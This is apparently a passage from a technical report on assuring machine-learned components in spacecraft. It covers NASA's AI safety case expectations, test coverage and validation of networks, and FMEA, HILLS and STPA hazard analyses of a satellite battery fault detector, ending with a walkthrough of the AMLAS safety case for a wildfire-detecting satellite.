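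The main new document is the AI safety case, which records the hazards, the safeguards, the operating conditions and the remaining risk. NASA recommends reviewing it at key decision points, where a senior official decides whether a project may enter its next phase. The official draws on the design reviews but also commits money and accepts risk. One decision follows the spacecraft's preliminary design review, when engineers can still change the design in response to the safety case, for example by adding a light sensor. Another comes before launch, when the safety case should contain test results from the flight hardware. A later section works through a complete safety case for a wildfire-detecting satellite.

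The table sorts NASA's main expectations into the three layers and adds an example for the telescope.

| Layer | Expectations | Possible evidence for the telescope |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Recorded origin and representativeness; validation of simulated data; limits on drift that trigger retraining | Simulator versions, camera settings, and the share of pictures with the Earth in view |
| Model | Acceptance thresholds; confidence figures that match accuracy; versioned weights and settings | Misses on a fixed set of dangerous pictures; a record from which another team can repeat the training |
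| System | Safety case; run-time monitoring with an automatic cut-off; limits on authority; a way back to an older version | A test in which the shutter closes after an invalid picture or a late answer |

Some expectations involve more than one layer. NASA wants calibrated confidence, meaning that about 99 per cent of the answers given with 99 per cent confidence should be right. Calibration is a property of the model, but it affects a system-level safeguard that closes the shutter whenever confidence drops below 99 per cent. That safeguard fails if the network gives wrong answers with high confidence for pictures with the Earth in view, even if its confidence is accurate on average.

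NASA's *Using Software Assurance in AI Systems* (2026) describes data quality as the foundation of reliable AI, and topic 8.25 lists many checks on accuracy, completeness and bias, all of which a team could run on data it already has. The National Academies go further and want engineers to specify what data to collect, analyse a first batch to learn how the environment varies, and then revise the specification. This order matters for a half-hidden Sun because a dataset can be accurate and free of duplicates but contain no examples of one.

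Much of topic 8.25 concerns generative models, with advice on prompts, document retrieval and agents that use tools. This advice suits operations work such as the Mars rover drives described later, but the topic gives less space to flight hardware. NASA's suggested metrics include the number of layers and attention heads, which describe a model's size but do not measure how often it makes errors such as failing to detect the Sun.

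### Test coverage for a network

For ordinary safety-critical code, NASA's *Code Coverage for Safety Critical Software* explains the requirement for 100 per cent modified condition and decision coverage. This strict measure, described in the first section, requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. NASA applies it to every safety-critical component in Classes A to D, while ECSS reserves it for its most critical category.

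NASA accepts that traditional code coverage does not apply to a neural network. Topic 8.25 instead calls for showing that each component of the network affects the output, but it does not define "component" or specify how large the effect must be. Engineers could use ablation, which means switching off one unit at a time and checking how the output changes.

Suppose the last layer of the telescope's network combines three units into a score, s = 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ − 0.3h₃ − 1, and the network outputs "Sun near" if s is above zero. For one picture, the units have the values 1, 1 and 0.2, so the score is 0.34. Setting h₁ to zero lowers the score to −0.46, and setting h₂ to zero lowers it to −0.26, so each of these units can change the output. Setting h₃ to zero only raises the score to 0.40. For a second picture, the values are 1, 0.7 and 1, and the score is −0.08. Setting h₃ to zero then raises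 the score to 0.22 and changes the output to "Sun near". Together, the two pictures show that each of the three units can change the output.

The test can reveal a unit that never does anything, or a layer that someone disconnected by mistake while preparing the network for flight. It can also show that the test pictures are too alike to exercise some units. But a network with random weights could also pass, because the test doesn't check whether the answers are right. A unit that responds to glare on the lens can pass just as one that responds to the Sun can, because both affect the output.

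A failed test is also hard to interpret. If two units do the same job, removing either one may change nothing, even though the network requires at least one of them. In ordinary code, incomplete coverage is often informative. NASA lists a missing requirement among the possible causes, since the unexecuted code may do something that nobody specified. An inactive unit does not suggest a missing requirement, because no requirement ever corresponded to it.

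Measuring the inputs addresses the hazard more directly. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) stresses that accidents can involve several conditions at once, and cites a camera that failed to recognise a white truck. Combinatorial coverage measures how many combinations of conditions appear in the data. Six operating parameters, each divided into ten steps, have a million complete combinations but only 1,500 pairs of values. Each picture contains 15 of those pairs, so 100 well-chosen pictures could in principle cover them all. Covering every set of three values would take at least 1,000 pictures. This measurement would reveal that the data lacked long exposures from a cold camera, provided the team had listed exposure time and temperature as parameters.

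A project that cannot reach 100 per cent coverage can request a waiver from NASA's technical authority, with a written rationale. Full coverage is hard to achieve for VxWorks, a commercial operating system, so NASA already lets projects rely partly on the supplier's certification and the product's record of use, as long as they test the critical functions thoroughly. A newly trained network has neither a certificate nor a record of use, so its waiver would need stronger evidence from other sources. A team could claim 100 per cent by reporting only the coverage of the network's loops, but avoiding a waiver this way would be worse than requesting one honestly.

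### Validation beyond the test set

NPR 7150.2D also requires project managers to validate requirements, so that the software will perform as intended in the customer's environment. For AI, NASA interprets this to mean validating the model on data beyond the training and test sets. A test set usually comes from the same source as the training set. If the telescope team generates 100,000 pictures with a simulator and sets aside 10,000 for testing, those 10,000 contain whatever mistakes the simulator makes.

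NASA calls this "model-of-model risk", because the network is a model of the simulator, which is a model of the world. For example, if a version of the network estimated the angle to the Sun to within 1 degree of the simulator's answer, and the simulator was within 2 degrees of the real camera, the network could be wrong by up to 3 degrees. Tests on simulated pictures would reveal only the difference between the network and the simulator. The team could find the remaining error by testing the network on new pictures taken with the flight camera and a Sun-strength lamp, or on pictures from an earlier mission.

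Even a small set of new pictures can expose a serious problem. Suppose the network makes 20 errors on 10,000 simulated test pictures (0.2 per cent) and 12 errors on 300 laboratory pictures (4 per cent). With 95 per cent confidence, the true error rate in the laboratory lies between about 2 and 7 per cent, so chance cannot explain the difference. One possible cause is that the simulator draws the Sun as a neat disc, while the real camera records a bright smear.

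A good result on the same 300 pictures would prove much less. Even if the network made no errors, the team could conclude only that its error rate is below 1 per cent, a limit five times the rate measured on the simulated pictures. The laboratory pictures would also omit any condition that the laboratory cannot reproduce, such as years of radiation damage to the lens. If the team retrains the network on these pictures, they become training data, and the team needs new ones for the next validation.

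Of the two adaptations, validation on new data is far more useful to a review board because it can show that the network gives wrong answers in realistic conditions. Ablation shows only that the network's parts have some influence, but it takes little effort and is worth running after every conversion of the network.

### Whether AI may be safety-critical

In topic 8.25, NASA makes three statements that seem to conflict. It recommends that, until agency policy changes, projects use AI only where it is not safety-critical, unless the appropriate authority approves a documented safety case and risk controls. In a list for software managers, it adds that there is not yet a provable way to certify AI for safety-critical roles, and that projects must keep human oversight and independent verification. Later, it allows AI as safety-critical code if the project develops and vets a plan for development,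 training and testing. The project must also explain why it is using AI and whether the AI will act without other checks.

The statements are consistent if certifying a component and accepting a system are separate decisions. No known test or proof can establish that a network is safe enough by itself for any critical use. An authority can still accept a particular spacecraft in which the network does a limited job and something else catches its dangerous errors. On this reading, AI stays out of safety-critical functions by default, and a project that wants an exception needs a vetted plan before development and an approved safety case before use. Many existing uses of AI don't raise this question. For example, NASA uses learned models to predict hurricane tracks, and those forecasts don't control a spacecraft.

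It makes more sense to treat the vetted plan as a first step towards the safety case, because the opening recommendation names the safety case explicitly. One could also read the permission as a separate route that requires only the plan, but that would be a weak safeguard. A plan describes how the team will train and test the network, and a sensible plan can still produce a network that misses the Sun in 2 per cent of dangerous pictures.

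Even on the better reading, Topic 8.25 does not name the appropriate authority or say how much risk that authority may accept. Human oversight is impossible for a shutter that has to close within two seconds, so the telescope would need an automatic check, and the safety case would have to justify using it in place of a person. An operator could oversee slower decisions, such as approving the next day's observing plan, if there is time to examine the answer properly.

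### Arguments in place of fixed objectives

Civil aviation has the same difficulty with requirements written for ordinary code. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, wants to introduce AI within existing aviation safety requirements. But DO-178C, the main standard for airliner software, consists largely of fixed objectives, some of which, such as structural coverage, mean little for a neural network. *Developing AI/ML Components (and their Standards) for Civil Aviation* (2025), a presentation from NASA's Langley Research Center, warns that the lack of suitable assurance methods makes development uneconomical and delays adoption.

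Overarching Properties offer another approach. Developers do not have to complete a fixed list of activities, but they must argue, with evidence, that their product has three properties:

- Intent: the written definition of what the product should do is correct and complete with respect to what people want from it.
- Correctness: the product does what the definition says under foreseeable operating conditions.
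- Innocuity: any part of the product that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

For the telescope, intent means showing that closing the shutter at 30 degrees protects the detector, and that the operational design domain includes every condition the camera will operate in. The training pictures cannot show this, because they only illustrate the definition. Correctness depends on tests with new pictures. Innocuity is the hardest to show, since nobody can identify the part of a network that the task does not require. Ablation can identify a unit that affects the answer, but engineers would still have to determine whether it responds to the Sun or to glare.

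The evidence for a fixed network trained offline on labelled examples falls into two groups. Evidence about the whole component has to show that it contributes correctly to the aircraft's functions and does not contribute to dangerous failures. A safety cage can help show this even when the network sometimes fails. Evidence about the model and its data has to show that the network handles new, disturbed and unexpected inputs, and that the data are valid and representative. A low error rate on the test set supports only part of this.

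This freedom makes more work for reviewers. They need little judgement to check whether a team has reached 100 per cent coverage, but more to assess an argument, which may be persuasive and still rest on an untested assumption. Developers may also prefer a fixed list because they know in advance what will satisfy the regulator. But for a network, the coverage figure on a completed list can be meaningless. A NASA project could build its AI safety case around the three properties, since topic 8.25 lists what the case should contain but does not prescribe how to structure the argument.

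## A hazard analysis in three layers for a battery fault detector

A safety argument can only cover hazards that someone has thought of. Engineers have several methods for finding them, which differ mainly in where the search starts. This section compares three of these methods using a hypothetical satellite in low Earth orbit, with a small neural network that monitors its battery. All figures for this satellite are illustrative. Once a minute, the network uses the past half hour of voltage, current and temperature readings to score how likely a fault is. If the score passes a threshold, the flight software puts the satellite into safe mode. The satellite then switches off its instruments, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions from the ground.

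Two hazards matter most. The battery may overheat or run flat while the satellite keeps using it, which could end the mission. The satellite may also be in safe mode when it needs to dodge a piece of debris. If the satellite enters safe mode unnecessarily at a quiet time, it only loses some observations.

Nobahari and Rezaee (2025), in *Smart fault detection in satellite electrical power system*, report an accuracy of over 99 per cent for a neural network that detects faults across a satellite's whole power system. Accuracy can be misleading when faults are rare. If one reading in 10,000 comes from a faulty battery, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99.99 per cent of the time. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists this imbalance between normal and faulty readings among the reasons spacecraft telemetry is difficult, along with noise and irregular readings.

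### FMEA: one failure at a time

A failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. ECSS's list of failure modes for learned components covers functions that do not run, run wrongly or run at the wrong time, and inputs or outputs with the wrong amount, value, range or type.

| Failure mode | Example in the battery detector | Local effect | Effect on the satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
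| Function not performed | The program crashes | No score | The battery has no protection until a restart |
| Performed wrongly | An overheating battery gets a low score | No alarm | The battery overheats in use |
| Wrong timing | The score arrives ten minutes late | Late alarm | Safe mode starts after the damage |
| Wrong amount of data | The current readings are missing | Score based on incomplete data | A missed fault or an unnecessary safe mode |
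| Incorrect value | The temperature sensor reads 8 degrees too low | A hot battery looks normal | The battery overheats in use |
| Out of range | A glitch produces a negative voltage | Meaningless score | A missed fault or an unnecessary safe mode |
| Wrong type | The software reads −1 degree as 255 | A cold battery looks extremely hot | An unnecessary safe mode |

Most of these rows would apply to any flight software, and engineers know the remedies. A timer can restart a crashed program, and a range check can reject a negative voltage. Nearly all the problems specific to a learned component fall in the row "performed wrongly". A low score for an overheating battery could come from bad labels, missing data or an unsuitable network, and each needs a different remedy.

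The ECSS table has a column for the cause of each failure, but the only causes in the accompanying list are incorrect implementation and faulty inputs or outputs. A mislabelled training set doesn't fit well under either. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an extended version, AI-FMEA, whose causes also include data, people and organisations. For each failure mode, engineers record typical causes, signals that would reveal it and controls that would limit it. These causes include label noise, confidence figures that do not match accuracy, and automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

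This gives engineers much more to write in the cause column. But they still examine one failure at a time, and *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) warns that FMEA can miss interactions between failures.

### HILLS: guidewords on three levels

The chemical industry developed a different method in the 1970s, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team of experts divides a plant into nodes, such as pipes or tanks, and combines guidewords like "no", "more" or "late" with an attribute of each node to describe possible deviations. For example, "no" and "flow" give "no flow" in a cooling pipe. The team then discusses what could cause each deviation, what would follow and how to prevent it.

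Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, adapted this to learned components and called the result HILLS. They apply guidewords on three levels:

- The system level covers hardware, users and the flow of data between parts.
- The lifecycle level covers data collection, labelling, preprocessing, training settings and deployment.
- The inner-model level covers the layers of the network, or blocks of layers if the network is large.

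The researchers gave some old guidewords new meanings, so "less", which once meant too little water, now means too little data. They also added words such as "incapable", for data that nobody can label, and "perturbed", for data that an attacker has altered. They call a problem on the two lower levels a latent hazard, because it cannot do damage until hardware acts on it. This report calls such a problem a cause of a hazard. The HILLS levels also differ slightly from the data, model and system layers, since the lifecycle level includes both data and training.

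The researchers tried HILLS on an underwater vehicle that finds its dock with a camera and YOLO, a widely used object-detection network. They divided the vehicle and its development into 11 nodes. At the system level, "no action" led to an erratic path, because the current pushes a passive vehicle off course. One cause was a camera that sent no data, and one remedy was a second, sound-based guidance system. The lifecycle level added causes that would not appear in a study of the vehicle's parts, such as people mislabelling pictures. At the inner-model level, the team found that badly chosen settings could make the network discard useful detail from an image.

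Applied to the battery detector, HILLS splits the vague row "performed wrongly" into specific problems:

| Level | Node and deviation | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| System | Temperature reading: none | The sensor stops, the software repeats its last value, and the battery seems stable |
| Lifecycle | Data collection: part of | The training archive contains no faults that began in the Earth's shadow |
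| Inner model | Feature extraction: wrong | An early layer averages the temperature over 30 readings, which hides a sudden rise |

If the temperature jumps by 6 degrees for the latest three readings, the 30-reading average rises by only 0.6 degrees, which could easily pass for normal variation. An engineer who treated the network as a black box might see that it reacted slowly but would not know why.

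The evidence for HILLS is a single worked example. No second team analysed the vehicle with ordinary HAZOP, so nobody knows how many of the extra causes experienced engineers would have found anyway. Some remedies are little more than requirements. For labelling mistakes, for instance, the study suggests keeping the classifier's reliability on critical objects above X, but gives no value for X.

Connecting the levels was harder than filling them in. One approach is to match guidewords, so that "no localisation" on the lifecycle level is linked to "no action" on the system level. The researchers acknowledge that this works only if experts happen to choose the same words. They also tried a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each link between causes has a probability. But they filled in the probabilities only for illustration and describe practical use as an open challenge. HILLS can therefore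 help a team find causes in every layer, but it does not yet show how much each cause contributes to a hazard.

### STPA: actions that are unsafe in context

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), whose standard guide is Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), starts from the accidents that people want to prevent. The method grew out of accidents in which no component failed. Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Beginner Introduction* uses the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander as an example. When the lander's legs unfolded during the descent, their touchdown sensors sent a brief signal. The software responded as specified by shutting down the engines, and the lander fell to the surface.

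In STPA, a controller sends control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller can be software, a person or an organisation, and it chooses its actions using a process model, which represents the current state of the process. Analysts first define the losses, the hazards and the boundary of the system. They then draw the control loops, look for control actions that would be unsafe, and work out how each could occur. Finally, they turn the findings into safety requirements.

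For the satellite, operators control the flight software, which controls the power system. The detector provides feedback, but it is also part of a controller, because its alarm triggers safe mode. STPA checks the command "enter safe mode" for four kinds of problem:

- Nobody gives the command: the battery overheats while the satellite carries on working.
- The command comes when it should not: safe mode interrupts a manoeuvre to avoid debris.
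- The timing or order is wrong: safe mode starts ten minutes after the battery has passed its temperature limit.
- The action lasts too long or ends too soon: operators restart the instruments before the battery has cooled.

The interrupted manoeuvre is a good example of what STPA adds. Even if the detector correctly reports a battery fault, interrupting the manoeuvre in response could cause a collision. A more accurate network would not prevent this, so the flight software needs a rule for the conflict, such as finishing a ten-minute manoeuvre first unless the temperature passes a higher limit. An FMEA team might think of this while filling in its table, but the conflict would not appear in the list of failure modes.

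Such thoroughness takes a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) reports that analyzing even a system with 5 components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to controllers that learn by trial and error, describes STPA as a worst-case analysis. Engineers therefore need some other way to estimate which scenarios are likely.

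### What happened when researchers applied STPA to AI

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tested whether STPA needs major changes for AI. They analysed a linear model that warns doctors of blood poisoning in premature babies, a reinforcement learning system that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They drew on information from the development teams, published work, interviews and a workshop. The lead author carried out each analysis, and the researchers checked the hazards against the literature and with experts.

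The basic steps carried over, and the search for unsafe control actions needed very little change. Some of these actions came from malfunctions, and others from poor design choices, misuse or bad communication between teams. For example, model developers often had no channel back to the people who had collected the data. The researchers also found that a component's role can change with the rules around it. The infection warning only advises doctors, but if a hospital makes its use mandatory, it starts to control their actions. Similarly, a battery detector that only sends messages to the ground would take on a control role if mission rules required operators to act on every message.

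The most important difference the researchers found is that a learned component can change through retraining or acquire new uses, while STPA normally assumes that a system's capabilities stay fixed. After such a change, the safeguards may no longer fit. The three cases show that analysts can use STPA on very different kinds of AI, but not that it would prevent more accidents than another method, because the researchers did not compare their findings with those of another method or follow the systems until something went wrong.

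STPA, as usually practised, also leaves out the development process. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers on STPA and learned components, mostly about cars, ships and robots. Only two included the development process in their control loops, and the rest looked only at the system in operation. An operational analysis can show that the battery detector missed a fault, but the cause may be a labelling decision made two years earlier.

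The survey team proposed DeepSTPA, which treats developers as controllers and their decisions as control actions. For a car's emergency brake, the team found unsafe actions such as specifying an incomplete reward function, the formula that scores a learning system's results. DeepSTPA also covers the inside of the network, as HILLS does. The team judged that it finds more causes than ordinary STPA but takes more time and is harder to use. For the battery detector, including the people who label the data would probably be worth the effort. Studying every layer of the network in detail makes sense only if a simpler safeguard cannot compensate for the network's mistakes.

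### Analysing the data before collecting it

In *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (Journal of System Safety, 2023), Carter, Chan, Vinegar and Rupert propose that teams carry out a hazard analysis of the dataset itself before collecting any data. They point out that most checks count how often each attribute appears without considering how dangerous its absence would be.

Their version of FMEA treats missing or incorrect data as the failure. Engineers start with the list of system hazards, the data requirements and the planned data sources. For each attribute of the data, they ask what the model would do if it were missing or incorrect, and trace the effect up to a hazard. The team uses the results to decide which data to collect first. If a gap remains, they can fill it with artificial data, add a requirement to another part of the system, or report it to the certification authority.

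For the battery, this analysis would prioritize eclipses, when the satellite passes through the Earth's shadow. The satellite then runs on its battery, which cools and discharges in a way it never does in sunlight. An archive could contain millions of readings from eclipses and still have no examples of a fault that began in one, so the analysis would specifically require examples of eclipse faults.

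The proposal is a starting point for discussion and was not tested on a finished product. The car industry has moved in the same direction. Abbaspour and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles, recommends safety analysis of a dataset's requirements, design and implementation. They recommend combining HAZOP and STPA, which find broad problems early, with fault trees, which trace a known hazard back to its causes, and FMEA, which traces single faults in the data to their effects on the system. One of their example requirements asks for at least 10,000 images, all labelled. A program can check in seconds whether a dataset meets that requirement, but only the hazard analysis can provide the reasons for choosing that number and for deciding what the images should contain.

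Labels need the same attention, and producing them can take a lot of work. For ESA's benchmark of anomalies in satellite telemetry, operations engineers and machine learning experts labelled the events and cross-checked them with algorithms, as *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (2026) describes. *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (2024) calls for a standard way of reporting anomalies that suits machine learning. Without one, a labeller has to guess whether an operator's note such as "battery warm, watching" describes a fault.

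### One table for the whole team

After the system-level analysis, engineers can sort the causes they found by layer, as the table below does for five causes. The owner is the person who must produce the evidence, and the design review is the latest one at which the board should see it.

| Cause | Layer | System effect | Evidence | Owner | Design review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled faults | Data | The detector treats a known fault as normal, and the battery stays in use | Two battery engineers label the same sample independently; agreement for each fault type | Data lead | Preliminary |
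| Missing eclipse data | Data | The detector misses faults that begin in the Earth's shadow | Number of separate faults by orbit position and temperature; share of eclipse faults detected | Battery engineer | Preliminary for the data plan, critical for the test results |
| Overconfidence | Model | A confident "normal" prevents a backup check from starting | Confidence compared with accuracy on new faults, including eclipse faults | Machine learning lead | Critical |
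| Late output | System | Safe mode starts after the battery is damaged | Longest delay from sensor to command on a fully loaded flight processor | Flight software lead | Qualification |
| Operators who ignore alarms | System | A real fault continues, or operators switch the detector off | False alarms in a simulated month of operations; a drill with a hidden fault | Operations manager | Acceptance |

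The board sees the evidence on data early, because a gap found later would mean retraining the network. The delay, though, depends on everything else that runs on the flight processor, so measuring it early on a desktop computer would prove little. The safety case in the next section uses AMLAS, a method for organising such evidence into an argument.

The table does not show how large each problem is. For that, engineers have to follow the numbers from one layer to the next.

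### From error rates to hazards

A false alarm rate that looks excellent in a test report can still put a satellite out of service for much of its mission. At one reading a minute, the detector checks 1,440 readings a day. If it raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of healthy readings, the satellite gets 1.44 false alarms a day, or about 526 a year. Suppose each one triggers safe mode and operators need six hours to recover. The satellite would work for about 17 hours on average before the next false alarm, and would lose roughly a quarter of its time.

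A common remedy is to require three alarms in a row. If errors on successive readings were independent, the chance of three false alarms would be 0.001³, or one in a billion, and the satellite would enter safe mode by mistake about once in 1,900 years.

But successive readings are hardly ever independent. If an unusually cold battery causes a false alarm, the battery will still be cold a minute later, and most of the network's half hour of input data will be the same. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of readings still give false alarms, but that after one false alarm the next reading has an 80 per cent chance of giving another. The false alarms then come in runs that last five readings on average, so there are 1.44 / 5 = 0.288 runs a day. The chance that a run lasts at least three readings is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The result is 0.184 false safe modes a day, or about one every five and a half days.

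Without the rule, each run would trigger one safe mode, about every three and a half days. The rule therefore removes 36 per cent of the false safe modes, whereas the calculation assuming independence gave a reduction by a factor of a million. The team can find out which case applies by applying the detector to a long recording of healthy telemetry and counting the runs.

The rule also slows the response to real faults. If the detector has an independent 50% chance of recognising a faint fault on each reading, it takes an average of two readings to raise one alarm and 14 to raise three in a row. If the battery can overheat within ten minutes, the rule makes the dangerous hazard more likely, even though it was meant to spare the operators.

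The same approach links a gap in the training data to the loss of the battery. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs once every five years on average, and 40 per cent of such faults begin in eclipse. The detector misses 2 per cent of faults in sunlight but half of those in eclipse, because it lacks training data for them. Overall, it misses 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 21.2 per cent. A simple temperature switch serves as a backup but fails to act on one in ten of the faults the detector misses. Faults that get past both therefore occur at a rate of 0.2 × 0.212 × 0.1 = 0.0042 a year, or one in about 240 years.

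Better data could bring the eclipse misses down to 2 per cent, which would lower the rate to one in 2,500 years. A better switch that failed only once in a hundred times would achieve almost the same without retraining. The cheapest remedy is therefore probably in the system layer, even though the cause is in the data layer. Multiplying the figures is valid only if the switch's failure rate is the same for the faults that the detector misses. If the detector and the switch depend on the same temperature sensor, and it reads 8 degrees too low, they can fail together.

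### What sorting by layer can hide

Some safety researchers would object to dividing the problem this way. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) draws on Leveson's work to argue that safety belongs to the whole system, including its users and institutions, and that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The HILLS researchers describe their use of levels as "divide and conquer", but in this view AI systems are too closely entangled with people and other technology for engineers to rely on that approach alone.

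The satellite could fail in this way. Suppose the battery gets warm while charging, and the detector correctly raises an alarm. Safe mode switches off the instruments and turns the solar panels fully towards the Sun. The satellite now produces more power and uses less, so more current flows into the battery, which gets even hotter. The labels are right, the network is accurate, and the flight software meets its specification. None of the five rows in the table covers this hazard, and fixing the problems they list would not remove it.

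The row on operators places the cause of their errors in the system layer, which directs attention to the people who can do least about it. Dobbe cites another of Leveson's lessons, that an operator's error is a product of the environment. Someone who has dismissed 500 false alarms in a year will probably dismiss the next one too, and more training would not change that for long. The operations manager owns this row, but the machine learning lead chose the threshold that produces the alarms.

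These examples are good reasons not to begin with the layers, but weaker reasons not to use them at all. A team can first apply STPA to the whole satellite, which should reveal that "enter safe mode" is dangerous when a battery is overheating from too much charge. After that, the team can sort the causes into layers and assign the evidence. Rismani and colleagues make a similar case for dividing a system for analysis. They argue that the parts stay connected through shared control actions and feedback, so analysts can still follow a problem from one part to another. The team also has to decide who checks the labels and who measures the delay, and it can't do that just by stating that safety belongs to the system.

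The defence depends on doing the system-level analysis first and keeping track of its connections. It fails if a team fills in the table from a standard list of data and model problems and assumes it has found the hazards. It also fails if no one is responsible for interactions that span layers, such as how safe mode affects charging or what false alarm rate operators can tolerate.

Retraining can undermine even a careful analysis. Suppose operators dismiss every alarm for a year, including those for two real faults that lasted 30 minutes each, and the team uses the alarm log to label new training data. Only 60 of the year's 525,600 readings have the wrong label, so a random check would find about 99.99 per cent of the labels correct. But those 60 readings cover every real fault that year, so the retrained network learns to ignore the faults it was built to detect. It also raises fewer alarms,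 which leads the operators to trust it more. Dobbe describes a similar loop in predictive policing, where biased arrests become the data for the next model. To break the loop on the satellite, battery engineers would have to label the alarms independently of the operators' decisions, and the team would have to repeat the system-level analysis before uploading the new network.

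## The safety case for a wildfire-detecting satellite

A hazard analysis lists what could go wrong with a system. A safety case sets out the argument and evidence for deciding whether the finished system is safe enough. NASA recommends one for its AI projects, but published examples for learned components are rare. One of the most detailed comes from ACTIONS, a project in which the Glasgow company Craft Prospect and the University of York designed small satellites that detect wildfires and alert the emergency services.

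In *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023) describe their work as the first fully developed safety case for a machine-learned component. That is doubtful, because Borg and colleagues had used the same method to build a safety case for a car's pedestrian emergency brake, and released it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) several months before the wildfire team submitted its paper. The wildfire case is still unusually useful, because the team published its requirements, numbers and failed tests in enough detail for outsiders to check them.

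### Sending an alert instead of a picture

The design has eight satellites, each about the size of a shoebox, orbiting at 450 kilometres. As a satellite crosses Oregon, its camera takes a picture every five seconds. A neural network marks each pixel as fire or no fire, and the satellite sends the ground station a short text with the time and place of any fire. The fire service decides how to respond.

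Running the network on board saves transmission time. A full picture is 20.4 megabytes and an alert is 5 kilobytes. Over a link of 10 megabits per second, 30 pictures fill an eight-minute pass over the ground station, while 30 alerts take 0.12 seconds. The satellite can therefore send the alerts first and use the rest of the pass for pictures of the affected areas. When the safety case was published, the team had tested the network in a simulator but had not flown it.

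### AMLAS: an argument in six stages

The team followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) describe in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. They designed it mainly for models trained offline on labelled examples. It covers only the learned component and starts from safety requirements that engineers have already derived for the whole system.

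Each stage comes with an argument pattern, a reusable outline with blanks for the project's details. Engineers draw the argument as a diagram with the main claim at the top. They break that claim into smaller ones until each is supported by evidence, and note assumptions and context alongside.

| Stage | What the team has to argue | Main evidence in ACTIONS |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements assigned to it, in a defined environment | Descriptions of the satellites, the region and the network's task |
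| Safety requirements | The model's requirements correctly express the system's requirements | A written reason for each number |
| Data management | The data are good enough to train and test the model | Ten data requirements and an evaluation of the datasets |
| Model learning | The development approach was sound, and the chosen model passes internal tests | A log of design decisions; results on 1,000 labelled image tiles |
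| Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that its developers did not use | Images and results from a separate organisation |
| Deployment | The component still meets the system's requirements once installed | A simulated pass over Oregon with flight-type hardware |

A failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. At its top level, the ACTIONS argument depends on the assumption that the system safety process identified the right requirements. The safety case for the whole alert service would have to justify this assumption, but Hawkins and colleagues do not cover that larger case in their paper.

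### From a missed fire to a model requirement

The system analysis found two hazards. The emergency services might miss a fire, or they might go to one that does not exist. The team set four requirements for the alert service:

- It locates an active wildfire to within 200 metres.
- It informs the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting.
- It identifies 95 per cent of the active wildfires that the camera captures.
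- It raises no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month.

The three-hour limit depends mainly on the number of satellites and on radio contact, so the team did not assign it to the network. The network shares responsibility for the other three.

The model requirement for missed fires keeps the 95 per cent figure but applies it to fewer fires. The network has to find 95 per cent of real fires that satisfy the Schroeder conditions, a set of thresholds for labelling fires in images from the American satellite Landsat 8. The team also excluded fires smaller than 30 by 30 metres. Suppose one in five fires in the images is too small or too weak to count. A network could then meet the requirement while finding only 76 per cent of all fires. The small, weak fires are often the early ones, which are the most important for a warning service to catch. The team states the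 exclusions but does not estimate how many fires they remove.

To limit misplaced fires, the network's mask (the set of pixels it marks as fire) must extend less than 6 pixels beyond the real fire, or 180 metres at 30 metres per pixel. The requirement allows a total error of 200 metres, which leaves 20 metres for every other source of error, such as uncertainty about where the camera was pointing. In *A Modular Toolbox for On-Board Data Processing and Information Extraction*, Ireland, Donnell and colleagues (2022) report that the positions in their test were accurate to within 50 metres. The two errors together could therefore reach 230 metres, yet the project lists the requirement as met.

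The false alarm requirement also became looser. It covers only pictures that contain no real fire, so a false detection a few kilometres from a real fire would not count, although it could still send a crew to the wrong place. The last model requirement is that the network must meet all these limits across the listed land types, fire sizes and intensities, cloud levels, times of day and seasons.

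### What the data had to contain

The team turned the model requirements into ten data requirements under four headings: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. To guard against missed fires, the data had to cover combinations of all the listed conditions, include pictures with and without fires, and label every fire correctly. Five land types, three fire sizes, two intensities, five cloud levels, three times of day and four seasons make 1,800 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues judge the data well balanced but do not report how many pictures they have of each combination.

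Most of the development data came from Landsat 8 pictures of South America in 2018. The team chose areas in Chile and Argentina because they have large temperate rainforests. The pictures cover different seasons, but Landsat 8's daytime passes are all in mid-morning, so the pictures can't show the low sunlight of early morning or late afternoon, both of which are on the team's list.

The labels are a bigger concern because an algorithm produced them from seven of the satellite's colour and infrared bands, and nobody corrected them by hand. The network learned to reproduce these labels from three bands, one blue and two short-wave infrared. This is a case of NASA's "model-of-model risk", because the network learned to imitate another model. The team knew that the algorithm might label hot city surfaces as fires. After comparing some labels with the pictures by eye, it accepted a small level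 of error as normal for a large dataset. The data requirement is that all fires be labelled correctly. The team did not meet it as written, and instead argued that the shortfall was acceptable.

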